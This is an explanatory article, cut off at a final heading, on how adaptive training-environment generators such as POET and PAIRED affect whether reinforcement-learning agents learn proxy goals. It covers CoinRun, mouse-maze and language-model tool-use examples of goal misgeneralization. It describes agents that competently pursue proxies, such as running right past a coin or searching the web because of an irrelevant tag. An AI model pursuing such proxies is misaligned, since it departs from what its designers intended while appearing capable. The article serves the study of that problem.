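# How environment generators that adapt to the learner can shape the goals an agent learns

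## Proxy goals and generated training environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent usually practises in simulated environments such as mazes or video-game stages. The simplest way to supply these is to generate them at random, such as by drawing a new maze each time. Alternatively, a generator can use the agent's results to create, edit or select the next environments, so that an agent that has mastered short mazes gets longer ones. Researchers call this adaptive approach unsupervised environment design (UED) because nobody designs the sequence of environments by hand.

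The source of the environments also determines which features occur together with reward. Suppose the exit of every training maze is on the east side. An agent that always heads east does as well as one that looks for the exit, and training may produce either. The difference appears only in a maze with its exit somewhere else. Experimenters have produced this kind of failure several times with environments from a fixed source. They have run far fewer experiments with generators that respond to the agent, and for most of those methods, researchers still infer the effect on learned goals from how the algorithm works.

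### Levels, policies and curricula

A level is one concrete training environment, for instance a maze with its walls, the agent's starting square and a piece of cheese all in given places. The agent's policy is its rule of behaviour: for every situation, the policy gives the probability of each possible action. Running a policy in a level produces a return, which is the sum of the rewards collected, usually with later rewards counting for less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the expected return of a policy π in a level θ as V(π; θ) and compare it with the best that any policy π′ could achieve there:

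regret(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Zero regret means no policy would have done better in that level. Over many levels, return and regret are averages, weighted by how often each level comes up.

Those frequencies make up the level distribution. The usual practice, domain randomization, keeps this distribution fixed throughout training. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that this method cannot produce harder tasks as the agent improves. Their generator began with mazes that had short paths and few blocks, and added complexity as performance rose. An agent's curriculum is the sequence of level distributions it trains on.

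A fixed distribution contains the same share of each kind of level whatever the agent has learned. With an adaptive generator, an agent's bad habit affects its results, which in turn affect which levels it gets next. Those levels may expose the habit or leave it undisturbed.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of a wrongly learned goal comes from the video game CoinRun. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built the game for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles that kill on contact to reach a single coin, which gives the only reward in the game. The game's code can generate any number of different levels, but the coin is always at the far right.

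In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the end. After 200 million time steps, the agent reached the coin reliably. They then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

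The true goal here is to take the coin, which the reward function rewards in every level, including levels outside the training set. Moving right is a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels but different behaviour elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent stays competent in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing a proxy goal. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. The reward function was not at fault either, since it rewarded only taking the coin.

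The agent might have learned to move right, or it might have learned to head for the wall at the end of each level. To find out which, the experimenters made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just in front of the wall. The critic had thus learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions.

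An agent that runs right will also hit some coins by accident, so a success rate alone is misleading. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way took the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly account for the gap.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Random placement in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the original failure and also trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. That agent found coins anywhere in a level.

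A specific kind of variety helped in both cases. CoinRun levels already differed in layout and difficulty, but this did not prevent the failure because the coin was always at the end of the level. The 2% figure should not be treated as a general threshold. Langosco and colleagues tested no smaller nonzero share, and in the mouse mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, domain randomization sometimes needed around 10%. People also fixed the coin placement rule before training began in the CoinRun experiments, so those experiments do not show whether a generator would have found the useful levels and kept them.

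### Why training cannot see the goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), published two years before the coin experiment, gave a general reason to expect such results. Training searches for neural network parameters that earn more reward, usually through some form of gradient descent, and it scores the network only by its behaviour. The network may contain an objective of its own, but any two objectives that produce the same behaviour on the training levels get the same score.

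One toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to either.

In a subtler example of theirs, pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, which lights ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp alone. An agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can. The training data contain a clue, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. But the two agents' outputs are the same, so a process that selects agents by their output cannot use the clue to prefer one of them, even with more data of the same kind.

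A generator adds an outer loop that sets the levels. Inside that loop, the learning algorithm shapes a policy, called the inner agent. The generator has the same limited evidence as the learning algorithm, which is the agent's behaviour and reward in the levels it has tried. If the coin is always next to the wall in those levels, no score computed from the results can show which of the two the agent is pursuing.

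Friedl, Ward and colleagues have since proved a formal version of the point in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. Suppose a training method may output any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, the method may output an agent that capably pursues the different goal on new distributions.

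The lemma shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Real learning algorithms are biased towards some of the policies that fit their training levels, and these biases may favour the true goal or the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to have an advantage when they rely on simpler features or produce reward more often than the true goal does. For example, running right seems to have been easier to learn than seeking out a coin.

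None of this requires the agent to contain an explicit goal. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with mesa-optimizers, networks that search through possible plans using an explicit internal objective. But they also define a behavioural objective, which is the objective a system's behaviour appears to optimize. Even a bottle cap has one in a trivial sense. The CoinRun result concerns only behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. In this subject, "goal" is best read in the behavioural sense. An inner agent pursues the corner of a maze if it competently goes there across many mazes, whatever happens inside the network.

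The behavioural sense of a goal still needs a test, or any odd behaviour could count as a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of an agent's paths. The first is that the agent is optimizing a reward function, and the second is that it is following a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. The test compares the probability of the paths under each explanation, averaged over many candidate reward functions or rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the paths are more probable under the first explanation but earn low reward under the true goal.

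They tried the test on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led to the old location of a moved target, and 0.0674 to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also objects that the definition is only semi-formal because it never specifies what counts as low reward.

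### Proxies that cost nothing

Proxies also appear in agents built on language models. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code helps. During training, every factual question carried an irrelevant tag. After training, they added the tag to school mathematics problems from outside the training set. With one tag, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of these problems, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without it.

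Tags attached to the mathematics problems during training did little to create the habit, and the agent had made hardly any progress on those problems. This is consistent with Langosco and colleagues' proposal that an agent must become capable before it can capably pursue the wrong thing. The tag's meaning also mattered. When Yang and colleagues gave the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, tags that suggested code, unneeded searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points.

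For generators, the habit's effect on accuracy matters more. In the condition with 40.1% needless searches, the agent answered 84.4% of the untagged problems correctly and 83.0% of the tagged ones. It could search, ignore the result and still be right. With a different tag, the drop was larger, from 93.4% to 81.6%. A method based only on reward would give little correction in the first condition, even if the behaviour looked strange to an observer.

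The useful levels are therefore distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy goal can reduce an agent's reward under the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy well. Even in a distinguishing level, a policy may follow the proxy and still collect the true reward by luck, as when the CoinRun agent bumps into a coin on its way.

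### A mouse that goes to the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it kept running to that corner after they moved the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built a similar maze with the cheese usually in the top left.

Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of levels and somewhere else in the other 1%, and the mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the mouse can always reach both the cheese and the corner, that the length of the route doesn't matter, and that a mouse heading for the corner doesn't cross the cheese on the way and stays in the corner once it arrives.

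| Levels | Return of a mouse that seeks cheese | Return of a mouse that goes to the corner | Regret of the corner mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The 99-to-1 mixture | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

On the mixture of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner scores on average only one hundredth below perfect. In practice, training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so it can easily leave a shortfall this small uncorrected. The mouse fails completely on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, but these levels are so rare that they barely lower its average score.

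An important property of any generator is the score it gives a level where the cheese is not in the corner but the mouse still follows the proxy and goes there. A generator that ranks levels by their true regret gives this level a 1, the highest possible score, so the mouse will meet more like it. A generator that favours levels the agent solves about half the time gives it a 0, because the mouse never solves it. The mouse's results alone can't distinguish this level from one that is far too hard. These scores are derived from the scoring rules, not from experiments. They also assume that the generator can compute its score correctly, which for regret requires knowing how well the best possible mouse would do.

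Scoring matters only for levels that the generator can produce. If its editing operations move walls but never the cheese, and every starting level has the cheese in the corner, the corner mouse earns a perfect return throughout training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels, and note that a setting without any would need a different remedy.

If a generator can produce levels with the cheese outside the corner, its selection rule determines how often the agent trains on them. When these levels make up a fraction s of training, a mouse that always goes to the corner earns 1 − s on average. Domain randomization holds s at 0.01, so this mouse earns 0.99. A generator that raised s to 0.5 would cut the average to 0.5 and make the proxy a poor strategy. But adapting to the agent doesn't by itself prevent proxy goals, because a generator that discards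 levels in which the agent keeps failing would push s towards zero and the mouse's average return towards 1.

The order of the levels may also matter, even when their mix stays the same. A mouse could spend the first half of training on levels with the cheese in the corner and the second half on levels where its position varies, or it could train on both kinds from the start. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that goals learned early can persist through later training on a different goal.

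## POET: selecting environments by difficulty and novelty

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) presented Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), an algorithm that generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot and trains robots to cross them. They wanted a process that could keep producing new challenges and agents able to meet them, without a fixed end point.

POET first rejects new levels that are too hard or too easy for its current agents. It then prioritizes the remaining levels that are least like earlier ones. For proxy goals, the difficulty test matters more than the novelty ranking because it can reject the levels that would correct such a goal.

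### How POET creates and selects levels

POET keeps a list of pairs, each made up of one level and one agent that trains only in that level. The list starts with a single pair, a flat level and a neural network with random parameters. As the agents train, POET creates new levels at regular intervals and tries the agents out in each other's levels.

A few numbers describe each level: the range of stump heights, the range of gap widths, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. A stored random seed determines the exact course generated from these numbers, so POET can reproduce it. To create a new level, POET copies a parent level whose agent scores at least 200 points, changes some of its numbers by a small step, and draws a new seed.

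The training method is evolution strategies, which needs only the total score of each attempt. It makes n copies of the agent's parameters θ, adds a small random change σεᵢ to each copy, and runs every copy in the level. It then moves θ by

(α / nσ) · Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here E is the score of a changed copy, σ sets the size of the changes, and α is the learning rate. Wang and colleagues used 512 copies. The update moves the parameters in the direction of changes that led to high scores. If all 512 copies get the same score, the scores contain no information about how to improve, so an agent learns nothing from a level that is far too hard for it.

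Each round of creation produces 512 candidate levels, and each candidate comes with a clone of its parent's agent. The selection then runs in this order:

1. The clone tries the candidate level. POET keeps the level only if the clone scores between 50 and 300 points.
2. POET ranks the remaining levels by novelty. A level's novelty is the average distance between its numbers and those of the five most similar levels, past or present.
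3. POET takes the levels in order of novelty and tries every agent in the population on each one, both as it is and after one training step there. The highest scorer becomes the level's agent.
4. POET applies the limits of 50 and 300 again, this time to the highest scorer. Levels that pass join the population until the round's quota is full.

When the population exceeds its maximum size, POET removes the oldest pairs. According to one passage in the paper, the lowest-scoring levels enter first, but the pseudocode and the general description both rank levels by novelty.

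The score limits are a form of minimal criterion, a pass mark that a candidate must meet to stay in the process. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) used one to evolve mazes together with neural networks that solve them. A maze could reproduce only if at least one network solved it, and a network only if it solved at least one maze. Wang and colleagues pointed out that this rule deletes a slightly harder maze that no network can solve yet, even if one could soon learn to. POET's lower limit therefore requires only that an agent make some progress in the environment.

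The first check applies the criterion only to the score of the parent's clone, so no other agent gets to try a level that the clone has failed. By the second check, every agent has tried the level, including the clone's original, and the criterion applies to the best score. Apart from random variation, that score can't be lower than the clone's, so the second check mainly removes levels that turned out to be too easy for another agent.

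### The walking experiments

At each time step, the robot earns 130 times the distance it moves forward, minus small penalties for tilting its hull and using its motors. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends. Wang and colleagues counted a level as solved if the robot reached the far end with at least 230 points.

The first experiment tested whether evolution strategies could solve POET's levels without POET. It used five levels that POET had created and solved, with wide gaps, rough ground, high stumps, a steep staircase, and a mixture of obstacles. Evolution strategies trained new robots from scratch five times on each level. The best scores on the five levels were 17.9, 39.6, 13.6, 24.0 and 19.2. The robots typically moved forward and then froze in front of an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

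The second comparison was with a hand-made curriculum that began on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings in small random steps until they matched a level POET had solved. The robot moved to the next step whenever it reached 200 points, the same score that lets a level reproduce in POET. It could train for up to as many steps as POET had used on the level and its line of ancestors.

Wang and colleagues graded each target level by how many of three thresholds it met, for stump height, gap width and roughness. Levels that met one threshold were "challenging", those that met two were "very challenging", and those that met all three were "extremely challenging". Agents trained with the curriculum often solved challenging levels but failed on the harder grades. In each of its three runs, POET produced agents that solved levels of all three grades. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor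 cores.

These comparisons start from levels that POET had already solved, so they don't show that it could solve a level chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues say that it offers no such guarantee. There were also few runs, and Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020) remarked in *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* that POET's dynamics were still largely unknown for that reason.

Transfers between levels were essential. In each run, POET made about 19,000 attempts to replace a level's agent with a better one from another level, and about half succeeded. When Wang and colleagues turned transfers off in three further runs, POET solved no extremely challenging levels.

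In one example, a robot learned to shuffle forward on flat ground without fully standing up. At iteration 400, a mutation produced a level with small stumps, which exposed a weakness that the flat level had not corrected. A copy of the robot kept stumbling there until it eventually learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the copy back to the flat level, where it replaced the shuffling robot and continued to improve. After 3,000 iterations, the upright gait scored 349, while the old gait scored 309 with the same amount of training.

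### Enhanced POET

POET originally described terrain with a list of numbers that could express only a few kinds of obstacle, so it would eventually run out of new ones. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The terrain usually starts out flat or sloping, but mutations can add nodes and connections to the network, allowing the terrain to become arbitrarily intricate.

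This encoding has no stump heights or gap widths to compare, so the algorithm instead measures novelty by how agents perform. All current and archived agents try the level, and the algorithm clips extremely low or high scores. It then replaces the scores with ranks, scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two levels is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks, so two levels are far apart if the agents rank in a different order on them. For example, a robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps.

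On the original terrain, this general measure produced levels as diverse and difficult as the hand-designed one did, but required 82.4% more computation. The 2020 version also made transfers stricter by requiring a newcomer to beat the best of the resident agent's last five scores, both before and after one training step in the level. The share of successful replacements fell from 50% to 22%, and POET reached the same results with about 80% of the computation.

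To measure progress, Wang and colleagues introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment counts if it was neither too hard nor too easy, measured against all agents from the run so far, and if some agent eventually solved it. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, its growth slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations, but it was still rising at 60,000.

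Wang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with other training methods on 15 levels, taken from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. They trained robots directly or through a curriculum that gradually raised the terrain from flat to full height. Both approaches could solve early levels but did significantly worse than POET on middle and late ones. This held for both evolution strategies and proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

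Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) got a less favourable result in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning* when they reran Enhanced POET with half as many active levels. Its count rose more slowly after about 13,000 iterations, which they attributed to the fixed size of the agents' networks. Each of their results comes from only two runs.

None of these experiments can show whether an agent learned a proxy goal, because the walking task rewards forward progress everywhere and the finish is always at the right-hand end. A robot trying to move forward and a robot trying to reach the finish line would behave the same way in every level. In CoinRun, researchers could test for a proxy goal by moving the coin away from the wall, but the walking task has no separate target to move. The same limitation applies to *LLM-POET* (Aki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2024), which uses a language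 model to design the terrain and scores agents by the horizontal distance they travel.

### What the rules would do to a mouse

The mouse and cheese example illustrates what POET's rules could do where a proxy is possible, though this is reasoning from the algorithm, not an experimental finding. Suppose POET trains mice in mazes, mutations can move the cheese as well as the walls, and every mouse in the population goes to the top-left corner. As before, reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1.

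A level with the cheese in the corner can reproduce because its mouse scores 1. If a mutation moves the cheese to the other side of the maze, a clone of the mouse still runs to the corner and scores 0. POET rejects the new level as too hard, although the maze may be no harder to navigate than its parent. POET is much more likely to accept a change to the walls that slows the clone down without stopping it. The population can then move on to harder and harder mazes, all with the cheese in the corner.

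The clone must partly succeed at the level. Suppose that the score is the success rate over many attempts and that the limits are 0.1 and 0.9. If the clone reaches the cheese by accident in 30% of its attempts, the level passes the first check. All the other mice then try it. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time would take over the level, but a mouse that always finds it would raise the score above the upper limit, and POET would discard the level as too easy. In the walking experiments, the upper limit was well above the score for solving a level, so a solved level could still enter. How often POET discards levels because another mouse can already solve them would depend on where the designer set the upper limit.

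The original novelty ranking would give a higher rank to a level where the cheese has moved if the numbers that describe a level included the cheese's position. But the ranking comes after the clone's test, so it can't restore a level that failed the test.

Enhanced POET's measure depends on the agents themselves. Take five mice, and assume that tied mice share their average rank.

| Population | Scores with cheese in the corner | Scores with cheese elsewhere | Distance between the two levels |
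|---|---|---|---|
| Five corner mice | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Four corner mice and one that seeks cheese | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.56 |

If all five mice go to the corner, they tie in both levels, so their ranks are all 0 and the measure treats the levels as the same. If one of the five seeks the cheese instead, the level with the cheese elsewhere gives four ranks of −0.125 and one of 0.5. Its distance from the other level, where all five still tie, is √(4 × 0.125² + 0.5²), or about 0.56. In this simple case, the level counts as novel only if the population or the archive already contains mice that perform differently from one another on it.

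If faster mice scored higher, the mice would be ranked by speed on levels with the cheese in the corner. The level with the cheese elsewhere could then count as new even if all five mice run to the corner, but it would still have to pass the difficulty test first.

ANNECS counts only the levels that pass selection and that a mouse eventually solves. New arrangements of walls can keep this count rising, so it would not reveal that the cheese never leaves the corner.

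### What transfers and a varied population could add

The outcome could be better if the mice differed. If even one mouse seeks cheese, then when its level reproduces, the clone also seeks cheese, so moving the cheese does not defeat it. The new level is more likely to be too easy than too hard, and a few extra walls could bring the score back within the limits. That mouse's line of descent could keep producing distinguishing levels even if other lines never do.

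Such a mouse could also spread through transfers, because in any level where the cheese is away from the corner, it would beat a resident mouse that fails. Among the walking robots, skills from one level repeatedly improved performance in another, so such transfers can work. Variety could also help start the process, because mice with different histories may make different mistakes, and one mouse may find the cheese by accident. Variety might also favour agents that pursue reward in whatever form it comes, which is a separate concern.

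Transfers are much less useful in levels where pursuing the proxy doesn't lower the score. When the cheese is in the corner, both kinds of mouse score 1. POET replaces a level's current agent only if the newcomer scores higher, so the corner mouse stays. The shuffling robot was replaced because standing upright earned more even on flat ground. A cheese-seeking mouse would need a similar advantage, such as a faster route, to replace the corner mouse in this level.

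Another problem is that POET pairs each agent with one level. Suppose POET admits a level with the cheese at the bottom right. The mouse paired with that level now earns less reward if it goes to the top left, but it can learn to go to the bottom right instead of learning to look for cheese. The population may see many cheese positions while each mouse trains on one at a time. A line of mice can meet several positions one after another through mutation and transfer, but POET doesn't require any single mouse to handle them all.

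The walking results give some reason to take this seriously. Wang and colleagues found that no agent could handle all or most of the first 80 levels that one run of Enhanced POET created and solved. Agents had limited success even in levels older than their own. Nasir and colleagues observed broader ability in agents from late in their runs, which they attributed to transfers exposing those agents to more levels. Both results concern how well robots walk on unfamiliar ground, and a robot could do that well and still have learned a proxy.

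Experiments with video games provide more direct evidence on transfer. Dharna, Togelius and Soros built PINSKY, which adapts POET to a game in which the agent has to carry a key to a door. The game's standard reward gives one point for taking the key, one for opening the door and one for each monster killed. Agents often concentrated on killing monsters instead of winning.

In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) found that transfers were more frequent when the reward function rewarded killing monsters than when it was based on winning quickly and staying alive. They argue that an agent that kills two monsters can replace one that kills a single monster, even though it is no closer to winning. This suggests that transfers spread whatever behaviour scores well in the current levels, including behaviour that the designers did not want.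 The result is not an example of goal misgeneralization, because the reward function did reward killing monsters.

Transferring agents between levels was valuable in the same experiments. Dharna and colleagues sorted the levels into types and found that, across eight runs, between 31% and 75% of solved levels had involved an agent transferred from a level of another type. But the 2020 study had already concluded that transfers were not enough to make the networks generalize.

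### Who decides that a level is too hard

The main problem in the mouse example is that POET measures difficulty using an agent that may share the mouse's flaw. Using the whole population instead would help if at least one member lacked the flaw. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* worked this way. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) also describes a system that evolves language models together with their tasks and removes a task only if no model in the population can solve it. Under such a rule, one cheese-seeking mouse would be enough to keep a level, but the level would still be removed if every mouse went to the corner.

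PINSKY judges difficulty using programs outside the population of trained agents. A level is too hard if a planning program cannot win it, and too easy if an agent that moves at random can. The planner simulates possible moves in a copy of the game, so it doesn't depend on what the trained agents have learned. In the mouse example, a planner with access to the true reward could find the cheese wherever it was, so PINSKY would accept the level even if every trained mouse failed. Selecting levels by true regret would also keep it. PINSKY needs a fast simulator for the planner to search, which many environments lack.

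Admitting a level doesn't ensure that an agent learns from it. In a PINSKY run whose levels could have several doors, 1,353 levels passed the planner's test, but the trained agents solved only 173 of them. A corner mouse could have the same problem when the cheese is far away. If none of the slightly changed copies of the mouse ever reached the cheese, they would all score 0, and evolution strategies would have no score differences to learn from.

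When Dharna and colleagues dropped the difficulty test altogether in their 2022 study, most of the generated levels became similar to each other. The share of solved levels fell from 83% or more to 61% with one door per level, and from 29% to 10% with several. Part of that fall may reflect levels that nobody could solve, and each figure without the test comes from a single run. Still, the loss of variety suggests that a generator needs some way to reject hopeless levels, preferably one that can tell them apart from levels the agents fail because they are pursuing the wrong goal.

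## PAIRED: measuring regret with a second agent

POET judges a new level by the scores of its own agents, so a flaw they all share can make a useful level look too hard. Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED) compares the agent in training with a second agent that learns alongside it. If only the second agent solves a level, the level is possible and the first agent has something to learn from it. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis et al., 2020) introduced PAIRED and gave UED its name.

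Comparing the two agents can expose a proxy goal if the second agent does not pursue the same proxy. If both agents pursue it, they fail in the same levels, and PAIRED may treat those levels as impossible.

### Why not make levels as hard as possible?

A simpler method would reward the generator for minimizing the agent's return. In a maze, the generator would then do best by walling off the goal, so every policy would score zero and the agent would learn nothing.

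Dennis and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated hopping robot, where the generator could apply extra torque to the joints. They limited the torque to a tenth of the robot's strength at first and raised the limit to the robot's full strength over 300 training iterations. After that, the return-minimizing generator drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's generator kept the task feasible, and the robots trained with it performed better under unfamiliar settings of mass and friction.

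Minimizing return would be a poor objective even if training worked perfectly. In an example from the same paper, a return between 75 and 100 counts as success and a return between −1 and 0 as failure:

| Policy | Return in level 1 | Return in level 2 | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Policy A has the better worst-case return even though it never succeeds, but Policy B has much smaller regret because no policy can succeed in level 2.

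Average return, which domain randomization maximizes, has a different weakness. Over five equally common levels, a policy that scores 100 in four and 0 in the fifth averages 80. It beats a policy that scores 75 in every level, even though only the second policy succeeds in all five. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimizing the largest regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. The proof assumes that such a policy exists, and that the gap between success and failure is wider than the range of returns within either category.

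Abdel Sadek and colleagues later proved that the return-minimizing objective also permits goal misgeneralization. Let v be the return that an optimal policy gets in the levels this generator chooses. A policy satisfies the objective if it earns v in those levels and at least v in all others, even if an optimal policy would earn far more in the others. If some mazes are unsolvable, v is 0, and both a mouse that always runs to the corner and a mouse that looks for cheese satisfy the objective.

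Abdel Sadek and colleagues took three generators that normally favour levels with high estimated regret and made them favour levels with low return instead. For most of the training distributions they tried, about 80% of the levels in the generator's store were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting mice did badly even when the cheese was in the corner, so they had not competently learned the proxy either. The researchers suspect that the mice received too little reward to learn anything.

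### One round of PAIRED

PAIRED trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, and the antagonist shows what return is achievable. The third network is the generator. In the maze experiments, a round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator builds a maze on a 13-by-13 grid. It places the agent's starting square, then the goal, then up to 50 pieces of wall. It also receives random numbers as input, which allow it to build different mazes.
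2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. PAIRED estimates the protagonist's regret from the returns of these attempts.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates all three networks. The generator and the antagonist receive the regret estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The estimate uses the antagonist's best return and the protagonist's average return. With M attempts each, it is

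estimated regret = max Rᵢ(antagonist) − (1/M) Σ Rₘ(protagonist)

The pseudocode in the 2020 paper computes regret as the difference between the two agents' returns, but according to the text, using the antagonist's best attempt reduced noise. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) gives the same formula with the antagonist's maximum return.

Neither agent controls the other's return, so each can increase its reward in step 4 only by scoring higher in the maze. Dennis and colleagues also trained both agents directly on the maze's ordinary reward. This led to more complex behaviour, probably because the regret signal is noisy, but their transfer tests used agents trained on regret.

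The generator gets no reward for an unsolvable maze, because both agents score 0. An agent that reaches the goal at step t of a maximum T scores 1 − 0.9t/T. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist scores 0.91 in a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.64 in one it solves in 100. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, the generator gets more reward for the easier one. The best maze for the generator is therefore the easiest one that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. As the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the generator has to build harder ones to keep getting reward.

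### What the equilibrium argument guarantees

The theoretical case for PAIRED concerns a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues also require the generator and the antagonist to be a joint best response to the protagonist, meaning that they could not raise the regret even by changing the level and the antagonist's policy together.

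Under that condition, the generator and the antagonist act like a single player that chooses both a level and a policy for solving it, and wins exactly what the protagonist loses. The most this player can win against a given protagonist is that protagonist's true maximum regret, because it can choose the worst level and the best policy for that level. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy for the protagonist minimizes the opponent's largest possible gain. At equilibrium, the protagonist therefore plays a minimax-regret policy, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since proved that such a policy can't sacrifice much of the true reward to a proxy.

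Without the joint condition, the guarantee is much weaker. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist and bring the regret to zero, so the regret in equilibrium can't be positive. If the antagonist did better in some other level, the generator would switch to that level, so the protagonist must do at least as well as the antagonist in every level. This is a high standard only if the antagonist is good. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* notes that, in practice, the generator can't train the protagonist any further if the antagonist stops improving or settles into a local optimum.

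Neither result shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) state in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the theory does not guarantee convergence.

### The maze results and later comparisons

Dennis and colleagues tested whether agents trained in generated mazes could solve mazes that people had designed. The agents saw only a 5-by-5 area and had to explore to find the goal. For each method, the experimenters trained agents with five random seeds and gave each agent ten attempts at every test maze.

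All the methods did well in simple layouts. In a test maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained by the return-minimizing generator and 0% for agents trained with domain randomization. In another test maze, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others never did.

Dennis and colleagues also tried versions without a fixed antagonist. One used a population of agents and calculated regret as the best member's return minus the population's average. Another used two agents and treated whichever was doing better as the antagonist. Both transferred better than domain randomization but worse than the original PAIRED. This fits the theory, because a generator can't coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing, but the experiment didn't isolate coordination as the cause.

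Later comparisons were less favourable to PAIRED. Jiang and colleagues let both PAIRED and domain randomization place up to 25 pieces of wall. Over eight test mazes and ten runs, PAIRED had an average return of 0.2, compared with 0.4 for domain randomization. PAIRED also did worse when both methods could place 50 pieces. In the 2020 comparison, PAIRED's generator could place 50 pieces and domain randomization only 25, which may explain part of PAIRED's original lead.

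In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) identify several reasons PAIRED falls short. The generator makes a long series of choices before it gets any reward, and the two agents change while it learns. It also tends to settle on a small set of designs too early. In the maze experiments, it often ended up building nearly empty mazes, which taught the protagonist little about navigation.

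The two main remedies tried were a bonus for keeping the networks' choices varied and training the protagonist partly to imitate the antagonist. Over 12 test mazes, agents trained with the original PAIRED succeeded in 24% of attempts. The bonus raised this to 45%, and adding imitation raised it to 59%. Robust prioritized level replay, which selects from randomly generated levels using a regret estimate that needs no second agent, reached 64%.

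Like the walking experiments with POET, none of these comparisons tested for a proxy goal.

### Two mice in the same maze

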